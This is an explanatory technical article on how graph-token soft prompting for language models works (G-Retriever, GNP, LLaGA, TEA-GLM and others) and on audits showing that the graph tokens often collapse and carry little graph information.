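The system then ranks nodes and edges by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The node most similar to the question gets a prize of *k*, the next gets *k* − 1, and so on down to 1. All other nodes get zero. Edges get prizes in the same way.

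High-ranking nodes may lie far apart in the graph, so the system looks for a connected subgraph that collects as much prize value as possible without using too many edges. This is a version of the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem:

S* = the connected subgraph S that maximises Σ prize(n) + Σ prize(e) − C × (number of edges in S),

where the sums run over the nodes and edges of S, and C is a fixed cost per edge. In a simplified version of the golf example, two nodes and one edge get prizes. "FedEx Cup" gets 2, "2012 PGA Tour" gets 1, and the edge labelled "award winner" between the record and Brandt Snedeker gets 1. Each edge costs 0.5.

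| Subgraph | Prizes | Cost of edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEx Cup alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| FedEx Cup, the record, 2012 PGA Tour | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The same, plus Brandt Snedeker | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus the node "Sports League Award Type" | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The best subgraph includes the record and Brandt Snedeker. A search for the most similar nodes would have missed both, because the record's code looks nothing like the question and the question doesn't contain Snedeker's name.

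The standard solver accepts prizes only on nodes, so He and colleagues convert the edge prizes. If an edge's cost is higher than its prize, they subtract the prize from the cost. If the prize is larger, they replace the edge with a virtual node whose prize is the difference, and connect it to the edge's two original nodes with zero-cost edges. The "award winner" edge above would become a virtual node with a prize of 0.5.

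On WebQSP, retrieval cuts the average graph from 1,371 nodes to 18 and its text from 100,627 tokens to 610. He and colleagues used the top three nodes, the top five edges and a cost of 0.5. When they varied the number of top-ranked items, the final score stayed between 69.8 and 72.5, with the best result at 10 and a lower one at 20. They report that the subgraph contains the answer for 70.49% of questions, compared with 60.81% for a method that retrieves single facts. The 70.49 figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to the system's final score on the same dataset. *Align-GRAG* (2025), a later system, uses the same objective but treats the result as a preliminary subgraph.

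### From the subgraph to the answer

A graph encoder now runs over the retrieved subgraph and produces one vector of 1,024 numbers per node. G-Retriever takes their mean, *h*, and a projector turns it into the graph token *t*. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, write the two steps out in full:

h = mean of GNN(S*),
t = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

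Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are trained.

He et al. name a graph attention network as the encoder in their method section but used a graph transformer in their experiments. That may be why *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026), which reuses their system, presents its own graph transformer as a change from the original. Both encoders use attention to weight a node's neighbours instead of counting them equally. The choice of encoder made little difference on WebQSP, where three encoders scored between 70.3 and 70.7.

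The retrieved subgraph also goes into the prompt as text. The text lists the numbered nodes and then the edges, each written as the number of its start node, its relation and the number of its end node. G-Retriever cuts this text at 512 tokens. If τ(S*) is the text and Emb is the backbone's embedding lookup, the backbone receives

[t; Emb(τ(S*)); Emb(q)].

He and colleagues included the text because a single vector didn't let the model name specific nodes reliably. They gave one version a graph token but no graph text, then asked it what animal was in the bushes in a scene and which nodes supported its answer. It answered that the animal was a deer, although the graph contained an elephant, and listed nodes and edges that didn't exist. In 100 replies they checked by hand, only 31% of the nodes and 12% of the edges cited by this version were real, compared with 77% and 76% for G-Retriever.

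Training uses the same loss as prompt tuning, but the trainable numbers are now the weights φ of the graph encoder and ψ of the projector:

L(φ, ψ) = −Σᵢ Σₖ log p_θ(yᵢₖ | yᵢ₁, …, yᵢ,ₖ₋₁, tᵢ, τ(Gᵢ), qᵢ).

The index *i* runs over training examples and *k* over the tokens of the correct answer. Gᵢ is the retrieved subgraph, and θ stands for the backbone's frozen weights. Gradients reach φ and ψ only through tᵢ.

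This loss doesn't directly reward a token for describing the graph. If the text already contains everything needed for the answer, training can lower the loss with a token that doesn't depend on the graph, and later tests suggest that this often happens.

### How large is the projector?

Di Francesco and colleagues report that G-Retriever's projector is 1,024 wide at the input, 2,048 in the middle and 4,096 at the output. Each layer has one weight for every pair of input and output numbers, plus one bias for every output.

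| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 | 2,048 | 2,099,200 |
| Second | 2,048 × 4,096 = 8,388,608 | 4,096 | 8,392,704 |
| Both | 10,485,760 | 6,144 | 10,491,904 |

The projector's total of about 10.5 million parameters matches a count from one of their saved models. That model passes a single trained vector of 1,024 numbers through the same projector and has 10,492,928 trainable parameters, 1,024 more than the projector alone.

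The whole G-Retriever module has 31,492,099 parameters, so the graph encoder accounts for about 21 million. The module is less than half a percent of the size of the seven-billion-parameter backbone, but the projector alone is 128 times as large as an ordinary soft prompt of 20 vectors. The encoder and projector must also run again for every new graph.

The projector's output layer grows with the number of tokens it produces. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, maintains a version of the system, *torch_geometric.llm.models.GRetriever*, that produces one token by default but lets the developer ask for more. With the widths above, a projector that produces five tokens would have about 44.1 million parameters. Systems that make one token per node can avoid this growth by applying the same projector to each node's vector.

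The projector seems to matter more in some systems than in others. When He et al. removed theirs and widened the graph encoder's output to 4,096 dimensions to compensate, the WebQSP score fell only from 70.5 to 69.7. When Tian et al. removed the projector from their system, Graph Neural Prompting (GNP), accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 87.2% to 79.4% with an 11-billion-parameter backbone.

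### Other ways to make graph tokens

The main alternatives from 2023 and 2024 differ in how many tokens they make, what they train, and how they reduce a graph of any size to a manageable set of vectors.

| System | Graph tokens | Source of the vectors | Reduction of the graph | Text beside the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 1 | Graph encoder, trained with the projector | Attention to the question, then a mean | Question and answer options |
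| G-Retriever | 1 | Graph encoder, trained with the projector | Retrieval, then a mean | Verbalised graph and question |
| GraphPrompter | 1 per node in question | Graph encoder, trained with the projector | One node's vector, after message passing | The node's own text and an instruction |
| GraphToken | 1 or more | Graph encoder, trained | Encoder output | Task question only |
| LLaGA | 111 | Text encoder and structural features; only the projector is trained | Fixed neighbour template | Instruction and list of labels |
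| TEA-GLM | 5 | Graph encoder, trained beforehand | One node's vector, expanded into five | Instruction |

GNP answers multiple-choice questions with the help of a knowledge graph. It matches words in the question and the answer options to entities, and retrieves everything within two steps of them. After message passing, the question's words influence how the system summarises the nodes. If H₂ holds the node vectors and T′ the question's word vectors, brought to the same width *d*, the system computes

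H₃ = softmax(H₂ T′ᵀ / √d) T′,

and then takes the mean of the rows of H₃. In this formula, each row of H₃ is a weighted mix of word vectors from the question, and the graph affects only the weights. A vector built this way could be useful to the model while containing little from the graph beyond which words matter.

Tian and colleagues added a second training task that depends on the graph. They hid some of the graph's edges and trained the system to distinguish these from random edges. The system scores an edge of type *r* from node *h* to node *t* as φ(h, r, t) = Σⱼ hⱼrⱼtⱼ. The full loss is L = L_answer + λL_edges, with λ set to 0.1 or 0.5. Without the edge task, accuracy on the science questions fell from 87.2% to 83.6%.

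*Can we Soft Prompt LLMs for Graph Learning Tasks?* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) introduces GraphPrompter, which assigns a node to a class, such as a paper to its field, or predicts whether an edge joins two nodes. The encoder processes the subgraph within three steps of the node, and the projector turns the node's resulting vector into a graph token. The backbone receives that token alongside the node's title and abstract. The prompt doesn't include the neighbours' text, so they can influence the output only through the token. Despite the system's name, this token is not a graph prompt, because it enters the language model rather than the graph encoder.

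GraphToken omits the graph's text and gives the frozen model only the encoder's output and a question, such as whether the graph contains a cycle. Because the model has no other source of information about the graph, training pushes the encoder more strongly to describe the graph in its output.

### LLaGA's neighbour template and TEA-GLM's five tokens

LLaGA keeps the neighbours separate instead of averaging them. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its template as a tree of fixed shape. The node being classified comes first, followed by a sample of its neighbours and then a sample of theirs. With 10 neighbours sampled per node, the template has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 positions, which is the length the paper reports. Predicting an edge takes two trees, or 222 positions.

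A paper with only three citations leaves seven of the 10 first-step positions empty, along with the 70 positions below them. LLaGA fills these 77 with padding so that every position keeps its meaning; position 2, for example, is always reserved for a direct neighbour of the centre node. When a node is well connected, most of its neighbours don't fit, so the sampling determines which neighbours' text can affect the answer. This matters when an attacker controls some of the neighbours.

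LLaGA doesn't need a graph neural network. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups it with systems that combine a text encoder's output with features computed from the graph's connections, and then train a projector. The prompt contains a placeholder where the software inserts the graph tokens. In LLaGA, the instruction around the placeholder tells the model that it has a graph centred on one node and asks it to choose that node's class from a list. The survey *Graph2text or Graph2token* (2025) shows that LLaGA's prompt opens with a line introducing a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant.

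TEA-GLM's encoder combines the centre node's neighbourhood into one vector, which a linear projector expands into five graph tokens. To help the backbone use the graph vectors, training also compares them with the principal components of the backbone's word embeddings, the directions in which those embeddings vary most. A contrastive loss pulls matching pairs of vectors together and pushes other pairs apart.

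LLaGA gives each sampled neighbour its own vector, so the backbone can in principle attend to one and ignore another. In TEA-GLM, as in G-Retriever, the encoder mixes the neighbours together before their information reaches the backbone. But LLaGA uses 22 times as many positions as TEA-GLM, and many of them may be padding.

### The gains that the original papers reported

The table compares frozen backbones with and without a graph token, and also includes a LoRA-tuned backbone without one. WebQSP scores are the percentage of questions for which the model's top answer was correct. The other scores are accuracy.

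| System and test | Backbone | Prompt tuning | With graph token | LoRA, no graph token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP, average of six question sets | FLAN-T5, 3 billion | 66.0 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| GNP, average of six question sets | FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 68.6 | 77.8 | 79.4 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | Llama 2, 7 billion | 48.3 | 70.5 | 66.0 |
| G-Retriever, questions about scenes (SceneGraphs) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 63.4 | 81.3 | 78.6 |
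| G-Retriever, whether two arguments agree (ExplaGraphs) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 57.6 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| GraphPrompter, paper topics (Cora) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 70.3 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| GraphPrompter, product categories (ogbn-products) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 75.1 | 75.3 | 79.0 |

GNP's gains varied widely between datasets. With the smaller backbone, accuracy on biomedical questions from BioASQ rose from 66.7% to 89.4%, but accuracy on questions about everyday physics rose only from 60.8% to 61.5%. On average, LoRA without a graph did better than GNP with a frozen backbone at both backbone sizes. Adding GNP to LoRA gained another 1.2 to 1.4 points.

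G-Retriever's gain on WebQSP is harder to interpret because the prompt-tuning baseline was weak. The untrained Llama 2 answered 61.2% of the questions correctly without a graph, but only 48.3% with a trained prompt and the graph's text. That baseline took 18.7 minutes per epoch to train, the same time He and colleagues list for graphs without retrieval, so its input was probably cut from about 100,000 tokens to 512. The LoRA baseline took 19 minutes per epoch, so its input was probably cut too. G-Retriever scored 63.8% without retrieval, so some of its advantage came from choosing better text.

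The learning rate may also have hurt the baseline. He et al. report a single rate, 0.00001, which is a fifth of the rate at which prompt tuning did badly in the comparison by Belanec et al.

He and colleagues also tested G-Retriever with parts removed. The WebQSP score fell to 54.6 when they replaced the graph encoder with 10 ordinary trained vectors, and to 57.0 when they removed the graph's text. They concluded that the token and the text complement each other. But replacing the encoder also removed the projector, so the first result doesn't isolate the effect of the graph.

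GraphToken, a baseline in the same experiments, scored 57.1 on WebQSP and 85.1 on ExplaGraphs, well above prompt tuning. On SceneGraphs it scored 49.0, below prompt tuning's 63.4, which fits the problem with the deer. The graphs in ExplaGraphs average about five nodes and each question has only two possible answers, so a single vector needs to hold much less information.

GraphPrompter's gain over prompt tuning ranged from 0.2 points on product categories to 9.9 on Cora. A graph attention network with no language model beat GraphPrompter on Cora, 84.7 to 80.2, but scored lower on the other four datasets. The text was sometimes enough without any graph. On PubMed, a set of medical papers, the untrained backbone reached 91.4%, compared with 93.8% for GraphPrompter.

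The 2026 evaluation in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* gives more recent figures for LLaGA and TEA-GLM. LLaGA classified 87.5% of the Cora papers and 92.1% of the PubMed papers correctly with its original instruction. TEA-GLM reached 79.5% on PubMed but only 12.1% on a version of Cora with 70 classes, which is still well above the 1.4% expected from random guessing. The two Cora figures aren't comparable because LLaGA chose from far fewer classes.

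### Newer designs: more tokens and question-aware tokens

Several systems keep G-Retriever's plan but change how they turn the graph into tokens. GRAG (2025) gives the question to the graph encoder, which can then weight the nodes differently for each question. GRETPool (2026) replaces the single mean with several tokens. Two of its variants, TopK and SAG, score the nodes and keep the top 44%. A third, DiffPool, learns to sort the nodes into a fixed number of overlapping groups and makes one token from each. GraSP (2026) keeps one token for every retrieved node and changes the function in its projector to the hyperbolic tangent.

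Di Francesco and colleagues compared these designs on WebQSP, giving all of them the subgraphs that G-Retriever retrieves.

| Design | Average number of graph tokens | WebQSP score |
|---|---|---|
| GRAG | 1 | 74.6 |
| GRETPool, TopK | 7.8 | 71.4 |
| GRETPool, SAG | 7.8 | 72.7 |
| GRETPool, DiffPool with 8 groups | 8 | 52.7 |
| GRETPool, DiffPool with 100 groups | 100 | 61.4 |
| GraSP | 16.7 | 81.5 |

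In their reproduction, G-Retriever scored 70.3 with a frozen backbone and 74.3 with LoRA. GRAG's backbone also used LoRA, and its question-aware encoder added almost nothing compared with the LoRA version of G-Retriever. Using more tokens didn't reliably help either. DiffPool with 100 groups produced about six tokens for every node in an average subgraph and still did worse than G-Retriever, which used a single token.

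GraSP had the highest score, but the comparison doesn't show that its extra tokens were the reason. Each result comes from one training run, and the systems also differ in their encoders and backbones. The GRAG and GraSP versions are adaptations of the published systems, and every system also received the graph as text.

The case for question-aware tokens is clearest when people ask several questions about the same graph. G-Retriever's encoder doesn't take the question as input, so the question can affect the token only by changing which subgraph is retrieved. Two questions that retrieve the same subgraph get the same token, even if one asks about the colour of a bowl and the other asks what is next to it.

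Di Francesco and colleagues tried a simple remedy in their own system. They add a transformed copy of the question's vector to the features of every node before message passing:

x_v = z_v + W_q q.

The matrix W_q starts at zero, so training begins with the original node features and brings in the question gradually. The extra layer has about one million parameters.

One test of giving the encoder the question used no language model. It trained the encoder to produce a vector close to that of the correct answer. On SceneGraphs, the correct answer ranked first among 19,997 candidates for 43.3% of held-out examples when the encoder had the question, and for 8.4% when it didn't. But some answers are easy to guess from the question alone, so a token that predicts the answer well may reflect those guesses rather than information from the graph.

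## Checking whether the language model uses the graph

G-Retriever gives its language model the same graph twice, once as a graph token and once as text. If adding the token raises accuracy, the increase doesn't show whether the token supplies facts about the graph or works as an ordinary soft prompt, which signals the kind of task and how to phrase the answer.

### Why training can leave the token empty

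The loss on a correct answer *y* splits into two parts. In the formula, T is the question with the graph's text, and G is the graph behind the token:

−log p(y | T, G) = −log p(y | T) − log [ p(y | T, G) / p(y | T) ].

The first part is the loss with the text alone, and the second is the change in loss from adding the token. If the text already contains the whole graph, a model that reads the text perfectly gains nothing from the token, so encoding the graph in the token would not lower its training loss.

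Real language models read graphs imperfectly, so a token could still help them. Di Francesco and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 2, without further training, whether pairs of arguments from ExplaGraphs agree. It answered 61.0% correctly from the arguments alone and 64.3% when the prompt also listed the complete graph. Adding the graph's text corrected 68 answers and made 50 correct answers wrong.

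### Benchmarks that text or graph alone can solve

Many standard benchmarks don't require a model to combine text with a graph. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* compares three kinds of model on six classification datasets. The first two in the table are built on Llama 3 8B, and the third has no language model.

| Dataset | Soft prompt and node text | GraphToken and node text | Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) |
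|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (products) | 74.3 | 76.1 | 93.1 |
| Photo (products) | 74.9 | 76.6 | 96.5 |
| History (books) | 85.0 | 85.9 | 83.2 |
| Arxiv (papers) | 76.0 | 75.5 | 73.0 |
| Cora (papers) | 28.7 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 18.2 | 53.2 | 72.3 |

On the first four datasets, replacing the graph encoder with ordinary trained vectors lowers the score by less than two points. On Cora and CiteSeer, the encoder matters a great deal, but the language model adds little, since a linear classifier trained on the projector's output came close to the accuracy of the full system.

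The Cora result probably understates how useful the text is. GraphPrompter's prompt-tuning baseline reached 70.3% on Cora with an older backbone, so the score of 28.7% may reflect training for only one pass over a small dataset. The high scores of graph neural networks don't show that the links alone are enough, because these networks also take node features as input, and on citation graphs those features usually come from the papers' text.

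The same paper introduces CLEGR, a benchmark meant to require both sources. Its 1,000 subway networks are invented so that a model can't rely on remembered facts. Half of the networks come with 22,000 questions that only need a lookup, such as what music a station plays. The other half come with 32,248 questions that need reasoning over the network, such as how many stations lie on the shortest route that avoids dirty stations.

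GraphToken and TEA-GLM did no better than soft-prompted language models on the reasoning questions, and G-Retriever did worse. The results were similar on networks about three times as large, and when models trained on subways answered questions about computer networks. But every model also received the network as text, so CLEGR shows that the graph tokens added little to the text. It does not test whether the tokens could convey the network without the text.

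### An audit in four steps

A developer can find out what a token contributes by changing only that token. Di Francesco and colleagues designed an audit that does this.

1. Compute the graph tokens for all test inputs and measure how similar they are to one another.
2. Keep the trained weights fixed and replace each token with the average token from the training set, then with another example's token, then with a token recomputed from another example's graph. Record how the score changes each time.
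3. Delete the graph's text from the prompt and repeat the replacements. If the token carries information that the text was duplicating, its effect should appear now.
4. Train a control system in which a single constant vector passes through the same projector. It never receives a graph, so any benefit it brings must come from soft prompting.

The second and third replacements in step 2 differ only when the graph encoder also takes the question as input. In that case, another example's token reflects both the wrong graph and the wrong question. Recomputing the token from another graph keeps the right question, so a drop in the score suggests that the language model uses the graph. G-Retriever's encoder doesn't take the question, so the two replacements test the same thing there.

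Step 1 uses three measures. The first is the average cosine similarity between pairs of tokens. The second compares each token's distance from the average token μ with the length of μ:

residual ratio = average of ‖tᵢ − μ‖ / ‖μ‖.

The third is the length of a token relative to an ordinary word embedding. Suppose two tokens are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and a typical word embedding has length 1. The tokens look almost the same, because their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, and their residual ratio is 0.1. But the part that differs, the second coordinate, is as long as a whole word embedding.

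The audit also needs a threshold for noise. When the researchers ran identical weights on WebQSP twice, 63.2% of the replies differed and the score moved by 1.04 points. They also swapped tokens that were the same to within 0.0003, and the score fell by 1.72 points with a p-value of 0.015. That result would pass a conventional significance test, although the swap changed nothing meaningful. They therefore count an effect only if it exceeds two points and has a p-value below 0.05.

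The average negative log-likelihood per token of the correct answer is a more sensitive measure, because it can detect a shift in the model's probabilities that doesn't change the reply. On this measure, the two identical runs differed by 0.0003, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.03.

### Token collapse in G-Retriever

The researchers found that the graph tokens were nearly identical whatever graph they came from, in every configuration tested. They call this token collapse. The table gives their measurements. The last column, the product of the two before it, estimates the length of the input-specific part in units of one word embedding.

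| Test and configuration | Cosine before projector | Cosine of tokens | Residual ratio | Token length, in word embeddings | Input-specific part, in word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaGraphs, graph transformer | 0.678 | 0.997 | 0.050 | 21.9 | 1.1 |
| ExplaGraphs, graph attention network | 0.457 | 0.998 | 0.040 | 24.4 | 1.0 |
| ExplaGraphs, graph convolutional network | 0.423 | 0.985 | 0.121 | 24.3 | 2.9 |
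| SceneGraphs, graph transformer | 0.630 | 0.993 | 0.088 | 84.8 | 7.5 |
| SceneGraphs, graph attention network | 0.693 | 0.998 | 0.046 | 87.6 | 4.0 |
| SceneGraphs, graph convolutional network | 0.428 | 0.998 | 0.048 | 97.0 | 4.7 |
| WebQSP, graph transformer | 0.593 | 0.996 | 0.057 | 29.4 | 1.7 |
| WebQSP, the same with LoRA | 0.621 | 0.997 | 0.050 | 37.8 | 1.9 |
| WebQSP, the same with Qwen2.5-3B | 0.589 | 0.997 | 0.047 | 22.8 | 1.1 |

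The encoder's output varies much more than the tokens do, so most of the collapse happens in the projector. The input-specific part of a token is small relative to the very long part that all tokens share, but it is still at least about as long as a word embedding, and on SceneGraphs it is four to seven times as long.

The input-specific part may still have little influence, because a Llama or Qwen layer rescales each vector to a standard size before computing attention. A shared part 20 times as long as the input-specific part then makes up most of the rescaled vector. But similarity scores can't show whether the backbone uses the input-specific part, so the audit next replaces the tokens.

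### What the replacements changed

For G-Retriever with its default encoder and a frozen Llama 2, none of the replacements produced an effect above the threshold.

| Change | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
| Average token | −0.18 | −0.35 | −1.84 |
| Another example's token | −1.26 | −1.20 | −0.92 |
| Token from another graph | −1.08 | −1.10 | −0.55 |
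| Token set to zero | −81.95 | −70.05 | −59.64 |
| Graph's text deleted | −19.13 | −51.15 | −28.99 |
| Text deleted, then average token | −0.90 | +0.45 | +1.04 |
| Constant vector trained instead (score) | 85.56 | 81.40 | 71.25 |

The second-to-last row gives the further change after deleting the text. Randomly rewiring the edges or replacing the node features before computing the token also changed the score by less than one point.

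Setting the token to zero lowers the score by 59.64 to 81.95 points, so the backbone depends heavily on having a token of roughly the right kind. On ExplaGraphs the score falls to 3.61%, even though there are only two possible answers, which suggests that the model has mostly stopped giving either one. The average token restores almost the whole score despite containing nothing about the current graph, so setting the token to zero is not enough to show that the graph is essential.

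The backbone also seems to need the token to keep the length it had during training. Shrinking G-Retriever's ExplaGraphs tokens to the length of a word embedding lowers the score as much as deleting them, and halving their length lowers it by 8.12 points. But a constant vector that the researchers held at word length throughout training reached the same 85.56%, then failed when they doubled its length.

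The constant vector matches or beats G-Retriever on all three datasets without receiving a graph. It also helps explain why ordinary prompt tuning did so badly in G-Retriever's original comparison. Ten raw vectors score 52.21 on WebQSP, while one constant vector sent through the projector scores 71.25. The projector accounts for that 19-point gap, through either its structure or its 10.5 million extra weights.

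The low learning rate, 0.00001, may be part of the reason. One early optimiser step moves each number in a raw prompt by about 0.00001. Each number in the projector's output depends on 2,048 weights. If the sigmoid's outputs are near 0.5, one step's changes to those weights can together move that number by about 0.01, roughly a thousand times as far.

Collapse can also make a system look resistant to text planted in its knowledge graph, because an attacker's edits have little effect on a token that hardly depends on the graph.

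### A collapsed token that still mattered

The clearest exception came from Qwen2.5-3B on ExplaGraphs. The tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.998, but computing them from the wrong graphs lowered the score by 4.51 points, a net loss of 25 answers out of 554. That drop passes the threshold, so small differences between nearly identical tokens can still affect the backbone's output.

The effect may be smaller than it looks. Because the encoder doesn't take the question, using another example's token should have had the same result, but it lowered the score by only 2.17 points. The change in the correct answer's likelihood, 0.014, was also below the threshold.

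On WebQSP, with the same backbone, the wrong token instead raised the correct answer's negative log-likelihood by 0.073, more than twice the threshold, while the score stayed within the noise. The average token raised the negative log-likelihood by only 0.011. Qwen appears more sensitive than Llama 2 to the small differences between collapsed tokens, though this rarely changes its answers.

### Newer systems collapse too

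The audit of GRAG, GRETPool and GraSP on WebQSP found cosine similarities between graph tokens of 0.998 to 1.000. In the systems with several tokens per graph, the tokens from one graph were also nearly parallel, so the extra tokens didn't give the backbone more distinct information.

In most of these systems, the input-specific part is also small in absolute terms. After averaging each graph's tokens, it comes to about 1.2 word embeddings for GRAG, 0.17 for GraSP and less than 0.02 for the TopK and SAG versions of GRETPool. No replacement passed the threshold, but deleting the graph's text lowered scores by 25.6 to 43.2 points. This part of the audit is weaker evidence than the G-Retriever results because it used one training run per system and didn't measure likelihoods.

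### The projector and the training loss

Part of the collapse comes from the sigmoid in G-Retriever's projector. For inputs near zero, the sigmoid is approximately σ(x) ≈ ½ + x/4. Substituting this into the projector's formula gives

t ≈ [ ½W₂**1** + ¼W₂b₁ + b₂ ] + ¼W₂W₁h,

where **1** is a vector of ones. The bracket is the same for every graph. Only the last term depends on the graph's vector *h*, and the sigmoid shrinks it to a quarter.

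An untrained projector already behaves this way. When Di Francesco and colleagues fed it 500 random vectors of length 10, the outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.992. At length 100, well beyond what a trained encoder produces, the average was still 0.735.

They then varied the projector and the encoder's training separately on ExplaGraphs. GELU, the alternative to the sigmoid, gives zero for an input of zero, so it doesn't add the same large constant. For the last two rows, they trained the encoder to produce distinct vectors without using the language model, then froze the encoder.

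| Encoder | Function in projector | Cosine of tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answer loss | Sigmoid | 0.997 | 85.56 |
| Trained on the answer loss | GELU | 0.914 | 73.29 |
| Trained separately, then frozen | Sigmoid | 0.992 | 84.48 |
| Trained separately, then frozen | GELU | 0.323 | 57.76 |

Only changing both made the tokens clearly distinct, and the score then fell below the 58.8% a model would get by always choosing the more common answer. Neither factor explains every case of collapse. GraSP collapses with the hyperbolic tangent, which also outputs zero when its input is zero.

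The low scores fit the earlier finding that the shared part of the token is useful. A single vector that must differ between graphs can't also be a stable soft prompt.

### A two-stage repair

The proposed repair gives these two jobs to two separate tokens. The first stage trains the researchers' question-aware encoder without the language model. It pushes the encoder's output *h* towards *s*, a text encoder's vector for the correct answer, and away from the vectors sⱼ of about 2,000 other answers:

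L = −log [ exp(cos(h, s)/0.07) / ( exp(cos(h, s)/0.07) + Σⱼ exp(cos(h, sⱼ)/0.07) ) ].

ExplaGraphs has only two answers, too few to tell examples apart, so on that dataset *s* represents the graph's text. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains a GELU projector for the graph token and a constant prompt token with its own sigmoid projector.

The repair lowered the cosine to between 0.10 and 0.20 in all six settings. The last two columns of the table show how the score changed when the graph token came from the wrong graph.

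| Backbone and test | G-Retriever's score | Two-stage score | Wrong graph, G-Retriever | Wrong graph, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, WebQSP | 70.33 | 69.90 | −0.55 | −1.97 |
| Llama 2, SceneGraphs | 81.35 | 72.50 | −1.10 | −5.30 |
| Llama 2, ExplaGraphs | 85.56 | 85.74 | −1.08 | −1.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WebQSP | 57.13 | 65.79 | −1.60 | −2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SceneGraphs | 76.05 | 72.65 | −1.15 | −6.50 |
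| Qwen2.5-3B, ExplaGraphs | 74.37 | 83.94 | −4.51 | +0.36 |

Qwen on WebQSP was the only case in which the score improved and the model clearly used the graph. On SceneGraphs, both backbones used the graph more but answered less accurately. Qwen gained almost ten points on ExplaGraphs, but a token from the wrong graph worked just as well.

A distinct token can carry information other than the graph. When the researchers retrained the Llama 2 system on SceneGraphs with all node features set to zero, the score rose from 72.50 to 79.65. Using another example's token then lowered the score by 9.60 points, but changing only the graph did not lower it. The token had become a guess at the answer based on the question. Anyone who ran only the token swap would have wrongly concluded that the graph mattered.

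The researchers also tried to decode the tokens by fitting a linear map from each token to a text encoder's vector for its graph. On ExplaGraphs with Llama 2, the correct graph had a median rank of 41 among 277 candidates, compared with 139 by chance, but the backbone didn't use that information. For Qwen on SceneGraphs, the median rank was 450 of 1,000, barely better than chance, even though giving the model the wrong graph hurt performance most in this setting. Decoding therefore can't replace the intervention tests, since neither a good nor a poor rank shows whether the model uses the graph.

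Some of the reliance on the new tokens came from memorised answers. The encoder picked out the correct answer for about 90% of its training examples but only about 50% of held-out ones. Training the two stages on separate halves of the SceneGraphs questions made the answers depend less on the token's content. It also raised the score to about 77, compared with 78.6 for G-Retriever trained on the same half.

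A simpler fix was to hide 40% of the edges from the text during training, so that the model would rely on the token for the missing facts. This failed, and the model learned to cope with incomplete text instead. With the full text restored, tokens built from other graphs' node features gave slightly better answers than the real tokens.

### Changing the instruction instead of the token

Another way to test a model's grasp of a graph token is to keep the token and ask for something different. In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues do this with an evaluation they call GTEval. They used the published weights of six systems and wrote ten versions of each kind of changed instruction:

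- rephrased, with the same task in other words;
- relabelled, with new category names that summarise the old ones;
- reversed, asking for the least likely category;
- random, with the task replaced by an irrelevant sentence about ducks planning a concert.

The table gives averages over the datasets tested for each system. Higher is better in every column.

| System | Original | Rephrased | Relabelled | Reversed | Random |
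|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.3 | 81.5 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| InstructGLM | 82.4 | 56.4 | invalid | 14.6 | invalid |
| GOFA | 70.0 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GraphGPT | 54.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 82.4 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.5 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.6 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 70.7 | 91.1 |

LLaGA and GOFA were stable when the instruction was reworded, but they still gave the paper's most likely category when asked for the least likely one or given a nonsensical instruction. LLaGA seems to have learned a direct mapping from token to label that barely uses the instruction. By contrast, rephrasing the instruction halved InstructGLM's accuracy on Cora.

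Weak systems can score well in the last two columns. A reversed answer counts as correct if it is anything other than the true category, so a random guess usually passes. The random test only requires that the reply contain no category name. GraphTranslator's high scores in these columns may be poor evidence of understanding, since it classified only 26.6% of papers correctly to begin with.

Training on more varied instructions helped only with the kinds of variation it covered. After LLaGA trained on rephrased and relabelled instructions, its average relabelled score on Cora, PubMed and Arxiv rose from 15.7 to 89.9. On the same three datasets, its reversed score fell from 2.7 to 1.6, and its random score fell to zero.

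GTEval tests how the whole system responds to instructions, so the token isn't always the cause of a failure. LLaGA's token might describe a paper well while the trained projector also pushes the backbone towards naming a category. The replacement audit and GTEval measure different things, and a developer would need both to know whether a system uses its graph flexibly.

### Graph sink tokens

Researchers often look for the tokens with the largest activations or the most attention, assuming these matter most. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang et al.) tests that assumption on LLaGA and TEA-GLM. It defines a graph sink token as one whose normalised hidden state reaches at least 15 in one of a few particular dimensions, while its values in most dimensions stay small. Dimension 1512 stood out in both systems.

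In LLaGA, the two strongest sinks were always padding tokens, which fill in for missing neighbours. The node to be classified was never a sink. The researchers compared the effect of removing the two strongest sinks from each input with the effect of removing two other graph tokens at random.

| System and dataset | All tokens | Two strongest sinks removed | Two other tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
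| LLaGA, Arxiv | 77.0 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| LLaGA, Cora | 88.4 | 88.0 | 80.5 |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 94.6 | 95.0 | 89.2 |
| TEA-GLM, Arxiv | 56.7 | 56.7 | 44.4 |
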